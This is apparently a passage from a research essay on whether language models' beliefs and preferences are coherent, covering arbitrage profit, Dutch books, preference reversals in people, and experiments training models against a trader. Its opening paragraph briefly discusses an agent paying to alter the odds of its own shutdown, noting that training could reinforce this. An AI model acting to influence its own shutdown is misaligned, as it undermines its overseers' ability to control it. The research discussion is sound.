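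The proposal also relies on training to remove a different inconsistency. Thornley and colleagues say that an agent that chooses its shutdown time at random but pays to change the odds is like someone who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect the rest of an advanced agent's training to discourage such waste. Whether it would depends on the reward. In the prompt above, paying raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so further training on the ordinary score would reinforce paying.

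## Coherence of language models trained without an exploiter

Events eventually show how accurate a forecast was, so a reward for accuracy can push a model's forecasts towards coherence, which for beliefs means agreement with the axioms of probability. This can happen even if nobody bets against the model. Preferences have no such check, because no event shows whether a model was right to prefer one writing style to another.

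### Arbitrage profit

An arbitrageur is an exploiter who combines bets to make a profit whatever the outcome. Arbitrage profit is the most an arbitrageur can guarantee per unit staked when the agent's stated probabilities set the prices.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave these probabilities:

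- between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The wide range consists of the two narrow ones, so its probability should be 0.7833. The model's figure is 0.0334 too high. An arbitrageur can buy a third of a $1 bet on each narrow range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sell the model a third of a $1 bet on the wide range for 27.22 cents. The arbitrageur keeps the 1.11-cent difference whatever the return is, because a return in either narrow range means collecting a third of a dollar and paying out the same amount, and no bet pays out otherwise. The three stakes add up to one unit, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0111.

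For any set of events, the general formula is

arbitrage profit = max_b min_j Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if that event happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The stake bᵢ is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. The arbitrageur chooses the stakes that maximize its profit in the worst outcome. This maximum is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

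Arbitrage profit also measures how far forecasts are from coherence. Andrews and Sarkar show that it equals the largest change to any single forecast in the repair that keeps this largest change as small as possible. In the example, the repair raises the forecasts for the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowers the forecast for the wide one to 0.8056, changing each by 0.0111.

Accurate forecasts can't be very incoherent, because the best possible probabilities are coherent. If every forecast is within 0.01 of them, the arbitrage profit is at most 0.01. But coherent forecasts can be very inaccurate. For example, a model that assigned probability 1 to every stock rising by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly coherent.

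### Why accuracy corrects small inconsistencies slowly

The repair also reduces the three forecasts' total squared error by about 0.00037, whether the return falls in the lower range, the upper range or neither. If the stated figures are inconsistent by *g*, the arbitrageur gains *g*/3 per unit staked, while the repair reduces the total squared error by *g*²/3.

| Inconsistency *g* | Arbitrage profit | Reduction in squared error from the repair |
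|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.0334 | 0.0111 | 0.00037 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |

As in the earlier example of two forecasts of 0.51, the accuracy gain shrinks faster than the profit. From the top row to the bottom, the profit falls by a factor of 100 and the accuracy gain by a factor of 10,000, so a reward for accuracy stops putting noticeable pressure on a model to improve long before an arbitrageur would stop making money.

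Scoring each question separately makes the signal even harder to detect. Suppose a model raises its forecast for the lower range from 0.4000 to 0.4111. Its squared error falls by 0.0132 if the return is in that range and rises by 0.0090 if it isn't. If 0.4111 is the true probability, the average improvement is only 0.00012, about a ninetieth of the typical variation. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting it would take roughly 8,000 such questions. If a grader scored all three answers together, the improvement would be 0.00037 whatever the outcome, so randomness in the outcomes would not obscure it.

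Training on accuracy can still make a model much more coherent, because the more accurate its forecasts are, the less they can contradict each other. But this coherence is a by-product, and it may not extend to questions that the training covers poorly.

### A forecaster before and after training

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate forecasts. The model has 8 billion parameters and reasons in writing before it answers. They used ten kinds of consistency check on questions about events up to 2028. One measure is based on the profit available to an arbitrageur, though its scale differs from Andrews and Sarkar's. The table gives some of the results.

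| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("A and B" against A and B separately) | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence (if A implies B, B is at least as likely) | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase (same question in other words) | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Disjunction ("A or B") | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| Negation (A and "not A" add up to 1) | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

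Training without an arbitrageur therefore removed only about a seventh of the opportunities for arbitrage. (The paper's main text reports a 44% improvement, which doesn't match its detailed results.) On a second measure of inconsistency, the overall improvement was 4%, and the results for negation and disjunction got worse.

The training data may explain why negation, the simplest of these rules, suffered most. Nearly all the questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. For these, the model gave one answer and the probability that it was right. Only about 2,000 questions had a yes-or-no answer, and they came at the end. The model therefore had little practice giving a probability to a fixed statement, and probably even less giving one to its denial. Since each open-ended question came from a different news article, closely related questions were probably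 rare too. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning from scratch, because Qwen3-8B had already been trained with some. It also compares only one trained model with its starting point, so another training run might have changed the results of individual checks differently.

### Similar accuracy, very different coherence

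Andrews and Sarkar measured arbitrage profit in 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Probably none of them was trained against an arbitrageur, though several of their developers don't publish their methods in full. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, a model saw the previous 60 daily returns. The researchers divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked about the 14 events that can be built from them, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked about each event in a separate session.

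The most coherent model was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

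This is roughly the pattern we would expect if accuracy were the main pressure towards coherence. When a model's inconsistent forecasts are each off by 0.2, the inconsistency can add up to 0.04 to the squared error of each, which is large when the Brier score is about 0.2, whereas being off by 0.002 adds only 0.000004. Further training on accuracy would therefore put almost no pressure on GPT-OSS-120B to remove its remaining inconsistencies. But the models also differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering, so the pattern could have other causes.

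GPT-OSS-120B's coherence was also fragile. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast to some prompts, and even a note about having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70% increased the arbitrage profit. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the profit by an order of magnitude. A model might reasonably treat somebody's optimism as weak evidence about a stock, but its 14 answers should still be consistent with one another.

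Useful information didn't reliably make the forecasts more coherent either. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range helped, but instructions to count those frequencies and start from them made the forecasts much less coherent, as did a relevant news headline. Randomness explains little of this inconsistency, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

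Arbitrage profit was higher when the questions were more complicated. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks, adding questions about their joint behaviour raised the average profit by 0.0024. Adding questions can never reduce arbitrage profit, because the arbitrageur has more bets to choose from. They therefore also compared sets of equal size, and found higher profits when the questions in a set were more tightly linked by logic.

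### One conversation or many

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in a single prompt, its arbitrage profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They tested three models on 30 groups of related questions about politics, technology and entertainment. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half the groups for nearly every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Google's open model Gemma 4.

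These models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers, but nothing keeps their answers consistent across separate conversations. An arbitrageur could exploit this by asking for each price in a new conversation. Most training on forecasts also gives the model one question at a time, so it does little to prepare the model for such a trader.

### Preferences with and without a right answer

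Researchers can check whether a model's preferences are consistent, but not whether they are correct. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across model sizes and families.

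To test transitivity, the researchers asked about every pair in a set of three options. One set contained telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, and varied the chance of winning $30 from 0% to 100% in 5-point steps. As that chance rises, a consistent model should switch from the sure payment to the gamble once.

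The continuity and independence prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so each question has a right answer that a model can calculate. Training on mathematics rewards such calculation, so better results on these tests may reflect better arithmetic rather than more coherent preferences. The completeness and transitivity prompts didn't always set a goal, so their results are better evidence of what the model itself would choose.

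Their completeness test asks each question twice with the options in opposite orders and accepts "Indifferent" as an answer. Without Thornley's extra dollar, it would miss preferential gaps, because a model that couldn't rank the egg against the album could pass by answering "Indifferent" both times.

### Transitive choices that still depend on presentation

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios without giving them a goal in the prompt. Each portfolio was described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Most were small open models or older commercial ones, such as GPT-4o.

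The transitivity score is the share of cases in which a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random answers would score about 0.5. The seven open models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Four of the five commercial models scored at least 0.987, but the fifth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857, so its preferences formed a cycle in about one in seven cases. Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one.

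The scores are high partly because a simple formula that rules out cycles describes these choices well. For the open models, expected return minus a penalty for risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly they favoured one portfolio over another. Such a formula is easy to apply to two numbers on a common scale, but one may be harder to find for job contracts or moral dilemmas.

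The same models' choices depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models put roughly 95% or more of their probability on one option's letter. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds between those two. On the researchers' index, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The lowest score means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

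Buchanan and Foster removed the effect of position before scoring transitivity by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. That is a reasonable way to find out what a model prefers, but a trader can choose the order. Suppose a model slightly favours whatever comes first. A trader could always list first the item the model doesn't hold, and charge a small fee for each swap. If the bias outweighs the fee, the model will swap back and forth between two items and pay each time, even though its averaged preferences are transitive. Adding a bad third option to some offers could have the same effect.

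Buchanan and Foster note that these influences rarely reverse a choice unless the two options are nearly equal in value, which would limit the fees a trader could charge. They didn't offer the models any trades.

Moral choices gave less orderly results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, again without reasoning. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness. The researchers varied the severity and the order of the options, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

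In 60% of the sets, a single ranking of the principles predicted the more likely choice in every pair. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 13% of the sets. A mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices in 22% of the sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistent choices when there was no ranking, in 87% of comparisons.

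Averaging each model's choices over all 12 sets hid most of this. Four of the five models had a transitive ranking after averaging, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. A model can therefore score high on transitivity for its averaged choices without following the resulting ranking in any single setting.

The two studies used different models, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, while Wasson and colleagues treated it as part of the result. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that models are more coherent about money than about morality, or that any such difference exists because training can check answers about money.

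### Stated choices and what a model will do for them

A money pump also needs the agent to give something up for what it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) investigated whether language models' stated preferences affect how well the models work. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility scale for each model and type of outcome. These scales predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the models passed transitivity checks.

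The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and grant abstracts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. Language-model judges compared the results without being told the promised outcomes.

| Comparison | Share of wins | Clear improvements (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
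| Plea for greater effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |

Each of the 28 comparisons covers one model and one task. The models could clearly produce better work, but the promise of an outcome they preferred didn't lead them to do so. Letting them reason first on the essay task made no difference.

Coherent answers may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would trade. A model with cyclic answers might avoid a money pump by refusing to pay for any swap. A model that ranks its options consistently might ignore that ranking when it spends a user's money. Zhou and Ackerman didn't give the models anything to spend, and they didn't test the leading models of the time.

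### Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning?

Most of these experiments compare different models, or the same model under different prompts, so they can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text), model size or the amount of reasoning before an answer.

Reasoning is the hardest of these to separate. Filbry and colleagues measured its effect by switching it on and off in the same models. In one task, a model had to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to, given all the probabilities it needed and the results of up to six experiments. The models' probabilities soon drifted far from the correct ones without reasoning, but modern models stayed close throughout when they reasoned, and their mistakes were mostly arithmetic slips.

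Since the network was the same in both conditions, extra computation at the time of the answer caused the improvement. Reinforcement learning may well have taught the models to use that computation productively, but turning reasoning off doesn't undo the training, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. Tak and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. If reasoning models satisfy more axioms, reinforcement learning could have made their preferences more consistent, or it could have taught them to calculate answers that fit together. In the second case, a trader who forced a quick answer might still find the old inconsistencies.

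### Must a language model be inconsistent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of progress will make language models fully coherent. He reasons that a language model selects the words most likely to follow a prompt, and the most likely description of a choice can differ from the best choice.

His argument about preferences uses the same arithmetic as the company board. Suppose a model treats four rankings of three actions as possible:

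| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 |
| B over C over A | 0.2 |
| C over A over B | 0.2 |
| C over B over A | 0.2 |

Rankings that put A over B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B over C and those that put C over A. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

This shows that a cycle is possible but not inevitable. If any one ranking has a probability above 0.5, the model's choices will follow it and no cycle will appear. Even when no ranking is that probable, cycles among three options are uncommon. A standard result in voting theory is that a cycle appears one time in 16 if all ways of dividing the probability among the six possible rankings are equally likely. Larger sets of options allow more possible cycles. Goldstein replies that training on text tends to leave models uncertain, and he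 assumes that their word probabilities reflect the meaning of what they say. He also accepts that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation, which fits the results of Filbry and colleagues.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about beliefs. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is correct.

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
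| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". A model that bets at these odds loses $40 on three $100 bets whatever happens, which gives the other side an arbitrage profit of about 0.13. Andrews and Sarkar measured profits from 0.002 to 0.2 in models that all predict the next word, so next-word prediction alone can't determine how exploitable a model is.

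Goldstein sets reinforcement learning aside as irrelevant to his argument, but it changes which answer a model is rewarded for giving. Under a Brier score, the best answer is the weighted average of the possible probabilities, not the most likely one. These averages are coherent, at 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". A model that answers 30% for A instead of 21% raises its expected squared error by 0.0081, so a reward for accuracy favours the coherent answer even without an arbitrageur.

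The preference cycle has no equivalent correction if the reward treats A, B and C alike. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the cycle, just as it can strengthen a habit of accepting swaps. When two answers earn the same reward and some other answers earn less, the more frequent of the two becomes more likely relative to the other. The three mild preferences that form the cycle could therefore become stronger.

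This assumes that the network learns the three choices separately. If it instead learns to follow one ranking in all of them, training could raise the probability of the leading ranking, A over B over C, above one half, and the cycle would disappear.

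## Training people and language models against an arbitrageur

The models in those measurements had probably never trained against anyone who profited from their inconsistencies. Economists began adding such an arbitrageur to experiments on people in the 1980s. Comparable work on language models is much newer and involves only small models.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Many people would rather play a safe bet with an 81% chance of paying £4 than a long shot with a 19% chance of paying £18, yet they put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, is much rarer.

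Suppose someone would rather play the safe bet than the long shot, but prices the long shot at £5 and the safe bet at £3, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader can sell this person the long shot for £5, take it back in exchange for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back for £3. The person ends up with no bet and £2 less.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who first reported the pattern in 1971, suggested that people asked to price a bet start from the prize and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that a reversal may therefore come from preferences that depend on whether the question asks for a choice or a price, rather than from intransitive preferences. The trader makes the same profit under either explanation.

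Reversals are common when nobody exploits them. The table shows reversals as a share of all the pairs of bets people judged in experiments with real payoffs. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran the second experiment hoping to discredit the finding.

| Experiment without arbitrage | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971 | 32% | 5% |
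| Grether and Plott, 1979 | 26% | 8% |
| Loomes and colleagues, first auction round | 28% | 6% |
| Loomes and colleagues, sixth auction round | 24% | 11% |

The last two rows come from *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), which used the pair of bets described above to test whether an ordinary market would remove reversals without an arbitrageur. The 175 students took part in repeated auctions for each bet in groups of five or seven, and the median offer set the market price. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

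After six rounds of selling, the number of reversals had risen from 59 to 61. They had become less one-sided, but the usual kind was still more than twice as common as the opposite kind. When students bought the bets instead, the total rose from 49 to 53. The same auctions did shrink another inconsistency, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it.

An auction penalises a wrong price only some of the time. If someone would be happy to sell a bet for £3 but asks for £5, the mistake matters only when the market price falls between the two. At £4, the seller misses a gain of £1. At £2.50 they are right not to sell, and at £6 they sell anyway. But an arbitrageur can choose trades that exploit the mistake every time.

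The losses from reversals in these experiments can also be tiny. According to Braga, the economist Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent answers in one standard experiment cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents per decision that the experimenters actually played out. Braga argues that the true cost may be several times higher, because Harrison's calculation relies on what people said the bets were worth. Even so, people had little feedback to learn from.

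### When the experimenters take the money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, studied what happens to preference reversals when someone can exploit them. Braga notes that they focused on the total number of inconsistencies, which can hide a change in the mix of kinds. In the selling auctions of Loomes and colleagues, for example, the total hardly changed while the usual reversals fell from 49 to 42 and the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19.

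Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made anyone whose choices and prices conflicted go through a cycle of losing trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who repeated the same tasks and lost money each time soon stopped giving exploitable answers. They also avoided arbitrage in new preference-reversal tasks, with bets on which they had not yet lost money.

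Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether the effects of arbitrage carry over to other tasks. People who had experienced arbitrage also reversed their preferences less often in hypothetical tasks where no one could take their money. Some of these tasks replaced cash prizes with environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

But people stopped reversing mainly by lowering the values they stated, especially for long shots. The person in the earlier example could avoid being exploited by cutting their price for the long shot from £5 to £2.90 and still choosing the safe bet. They may have corrected a mistaken price without changing their underlying preference, or they may only have learned which prices are safe to state.

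Later work by Cherry and Shogren, which Loomes and colleagues describe, makes it more plausible that people learned a general pricing rule, such as "don't overprice long shots". After being money-pumped, people also gave lower values to low-probability bets outside the preference-reversal tasks. Explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects, so if people did learn such a rule, they could learn it without losing money.

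Such a rule works because most reversals go in the same direction, but it can increase the losses of someone whose preferences reverse the other way. Suppose someone prefers to play the long shot but prices it at £2.50 and the safe bet at £3, so a trader can make 50p from them. If they follow the rule and lower the price of the long shot to £2, the trader can make £1.

People's preferences may also have been less inconsistent to begin with than they appeared. *Preference Reversals*, by Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, reanalysed existing experiments and found that stable preferences with random errors could explain the data as well as any model when people had an incentive to answer truthfully. If that explanation is right, some of the inconsistency that arbitrage removes may be error in reporting preferences.

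Loomes and colleagues doubt that people learn much in this way outside the laboratory. Professional arbitrage affects market prices, but ordinary consumers seldom meet someone who openly leads them through a cycle of trades, except in confidence tricks. People probably resist those tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent.

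### Repairing a forecaster's answers

Arbitrage can also serve as a way of correcting a model's answers without training it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that does this in three steps:

- It generates questions that are logically related to the one it has to answer.
- It asks an ordinary language model for a probability on each.
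- It works out the consistent set of probabilities with which an arbitrageur could make the largest guaranteed profit against the model, and returns the one for the original question.

Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation a probability of 0.6. Under Paleka and colleagues' betting rules, the arbitrageur's best probabilities are about 0.45 and 0.55. ArbitrageForecaster would therefore answer 0.45 for the event.

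This doesn't guarantee consistency, because the system corrects its answer to each question using different related questions. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. When asked the original question, the system combines 0.5 and 0.6 and answers about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and answers about 0.65, so the two answers are still about 0.1 apart.

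Repeating the process helps, although each repetition requires more calls to the model. Paleka and colleagues repaired answers from GPT-4o mini in up to four rounds, using checks based on negation, paraphrase, and a rule linking a probability to the probabilities conditional on new evidence. Answers became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, with the largest gains on negation. Repairing for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But consistency on other checks and the accuracy of the forecasts did not reliably improve.

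Accuracy did not improve, even though making a set of probabilities consistent can reduce its total squared error whatever happens. In the example of 0.5 and 0.6, the repair reduces the total by 0.005. But that total covers both answers, and a user who asks only the original question gets only one of them.

| What happens | Error on the event, before and after | Error on its negation, before and after |
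|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | 0.2500 → 0.3025 | 0.3600 → 0.3025 |
| It doesn't occur | 0.2500 → 0.2025 | 0.1600 → 0.2025 |

If the event occurs, the repaired forecast is less accurate than the original. The gain is guaranteed only for the pair, and it is about a tenth the size of these changes.

Paleka and colleagues also warn that a forecaster could pass several checks by answering 50% to everything. They suggest training a model to be consistent and having an adversary look for checks that it is likely to fail. But in their own system, the model's weights stay the same and the experimenters choose the checks.

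### Penalties for inconsistent beliefs and purchases

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that developers could add to training without knowing which answers are right. The penalty for inconsistent beliefs is the largest profit a Dutch book could make from them, calculated the same way as the arbitrage profits in the stock forecasts. Another penalty concerns purchases, so it is closer to the preferences that a money pump exploits.

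Suppose an assistant spends $10 a week on tea and coffee for an office, and the prices alternate from week to week.

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $8 |

In week 1, the assistant buys the mostly-tea basket although the mostly-coffee one is $2 cheaper. In week 2, it buys the mostly-coffee basket although the mostly-tea one is $2 cheaper. If it always values having more of either drink, the first purchase implies that it prefers the mostly-tea basket, and the second implies the opposite. By swapping the purchases, it could have bought the same drinks over the two weeks for $16 instead of $20.

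The economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function in which more is better if and only if the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind, direct or through a longer chain. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the contradictions are. A purchase counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of the amount spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Here it is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. Andrews's penalty is 1 − CCEI, or 0.2.

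A money pump index measures how much a trader could gain from the contradiction. A trader who can store tea and coffee could buy each basket for $8 in the week it is cheap and sell it to the assistant for $10 in the other week. The trader would make $4 for every $20 the assistant spends, or 20% of the assistant's spending.

The two measures agree in this example but can differ widely. Suppose the mostly-tea basket costs $9.90 in week 2 instead of $8, and nothing else changes. The trader then makes $2.10, or 10.5% of spending, but the penalty based on the CCEI falls to 0.01. The CCEI measures only the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction, and here ignoring a 10-cent saving is enough.

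If the basket costs exactly $10 in week 2, the penalty is zero even though the purchases still contradict each other. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids such ties with probability one, under some conditions on how the model chooses.

Money pump indices detect these cases, but they can change abruptly, which Andrews considers awkward for training. When the basket costs $10, the trader can make $2, or 10% of spending. If it costs $10.01, the assistant can't afford it in week 2, so choosing the other basket no longer contradicts its earlier purchase, and the index drops from 10% to zero.

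Andrews doesn't train a model with any of these penalties. The purchase penalty might have little to correct in simple cases. In one study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 had an average CCEI above 0.997 when it divided a budget between two goods, so the average penalty would have been below 0.003. Andrews suggests the test would be harder to pass with more goods and more purchases.

Passing such a test shows that a utility function can explain the model's answers so far. Its next purchase could still contradict them.

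### Training small models against a trader

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a trader can make a language model more coherent. The paper has a single author, and the models are very small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The models gave probabilities for statements about capitals, mountains, rivers and invented facts. Before training, their answers were often nearly coherent within one question format but differed between formats. A trader could make an average of 0.15 per unit staked against Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, by betting on differences between its answers to a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question about the same statement. The average was 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter version, which was most inconsistent on mountain heights and river lengths, which it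 had not learned well.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model to answer factual questions while a trader bet against its probabilities. The trader could exploit two kinds of inconsistency. If the model gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the probabilities add up to 1.2, so the trader makes half of the extra 0.2, or 0.1 per unit staked. If the model gives the same statement 0.7 in one format and 0.5 in the other, the trader again makes 0.1. Training minimised

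loss on the factual questions + λ · trader's profit,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Training a model against an arbitrageur is an easier way to remove inconsistencies than reinforcement learning. The arbitrageur's profit is a formula in the model's probabilities, so the training algorithm can calculate directly how to reduce it, even if the model never happens to refuse a losing bet. Penalizing that profit also puts more pressure on small inconsistencies than a Brier score does.

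### Coherent answers that say nothing

The first version of the training greatly reduced inconsistency on the kinds of bet the trader used. On statements held out from training, the median profit from negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the factual questions.

But two of the four runs achieved this by giving up accuracy. Some models gave every statement a probability of about 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth. No trader in this class can make a guaranteed profit from either kind of answer, so the penalty discourages neither.

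Dragonevskiy added a calibration term that penalises the squared error of the model's probabilities on statements known to be true or false. With this term and a lower weight on the trader's profit, eight of ten runs remained stable. Their average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% with neither the trader nor the calibration term.

Because the calibration term also rewards coherence, Dragonevskiy repeated the training with this term but without the trader. The table shows the profit still available on held-out statements.

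| Training | Median profit from negation | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual questions and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual questions, calibration and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Calibration alone reduced the profit from negation by more than half but did not reduce the profit from differences between formats. Adding the trader nearly eliminated the profit from negation and cut the profit from format differences by about 70%. This is the clearest evidence so far that training against an exploiter removes inconsistencies that a reward for accuracy leaves in place.

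In those runs, a formula gave the trader's best bets. A further experiment replaced the formula with a small neural network, which divided its money among four profitable bets and four decoys without being told which were which. By the end it put 75% of its money on the profitable ones, up from about half, and the model became about as coherent as it had against the trader that used the formula. However, the candidate bets were still supplied in advance, so the network didn't have to invent new kinds.

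### Untrained patterns and larger models

Dragonevskiy also tested kinds of inconsistency that the trader never exploited. One was transitivity between facts. If a model is confident that one mountain is higher than a second, and the second higher than a third, it should also be confident that the first is higher than the third. (This is a relation between beliefs, not the transitivity axiom for preferences.)

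The average profit from such inconsistencies was 0.0036 in the original model. Training only on factual questions raised it to 0.020, while training with calibration and the trader lowered it to 0.0015. In all ten runs, the profit was lower than in the model trained only on facts. Most of this difference comes from preventing the increase that factual training alone would have caused, because the original model had very little inconsistency of this kind to remove. The first version of the training, with the trader but no calibration, left the profit at 0.006, slightly above the original, so the trader alone may not explain the improvement.

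Protection did not clearly extend to conjunctions, where the probability of "A and B" must be consistent with the probabilities of A and B. In the first experiment, the profit available on conjunctions was 0.070 in the original model and 0.069 after training with the trader. Factual training alone raised it to 0.118, so here too the trader may have prevented some damage.

The results held in a second family of models. In Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the training cut the mean profit on negation from 0.221 to 0.076 and the profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061. Dragonevskiy then replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one meaning "it is false that", which was absent from training. The median profit was below 0.00001 with the familiar phrase and 0.0052 with the new one, compared with 0.126 without the trader. Changing a few words therefore brought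 back a small part of the inconsistency.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model was less reliable. Training against the trader again removed almost all the profit from negation and about halved the profit between formats, from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, answering only 51% of factual questions correctly, and another narrowly missed the stability threshold. Four later runs with a weaker trader penalty or a stronger calibration term avoided the collapse, but two runs per setting are weak evidence that the problem is solved.

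Low arbitrage profit can also be misleading at this size. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost every statement, including ones about invented people and places. Such answers can be coherent but far more confident than the model's knowledge justifies.

### Inconsistencies that the arbitrageur had not exploited

These experiments give different answers to whether protection extends beyond the trades used in training.

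| Method | Inconsistency exploited or repaired | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage against people | Conflicts between choices and prices | Fewer reversals on new and hypothetical bets, mainly through lower prices |
| ArbitrageForecaster | Negation, paraphrase and conditional evidence | No reliable gain on other checks |
| Trader training | Negation and differences between formats | Large gains on new statements and a new phrase, small gains on transitivity, no clear gain on conjunctions |

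Protection generalised most when one simple change could fix many cases. People could lower their prices for all long shots, and a model could learn to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the statement was about. Protection transferred much less to a different rule of probability. KataGo's defences were narrower still, since slight variations on a familiar attack could defeat them.

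A model might generalise well from one set of preference cycles to another, because the losing trades always have the same form. But nobody has yet shown this by training a model against a trader who exploits its preferences. Dragonevskiy's experiments and ArbitrageForecaster deal only with probabilities, and Andrews's purchase penalty remains a proposal.

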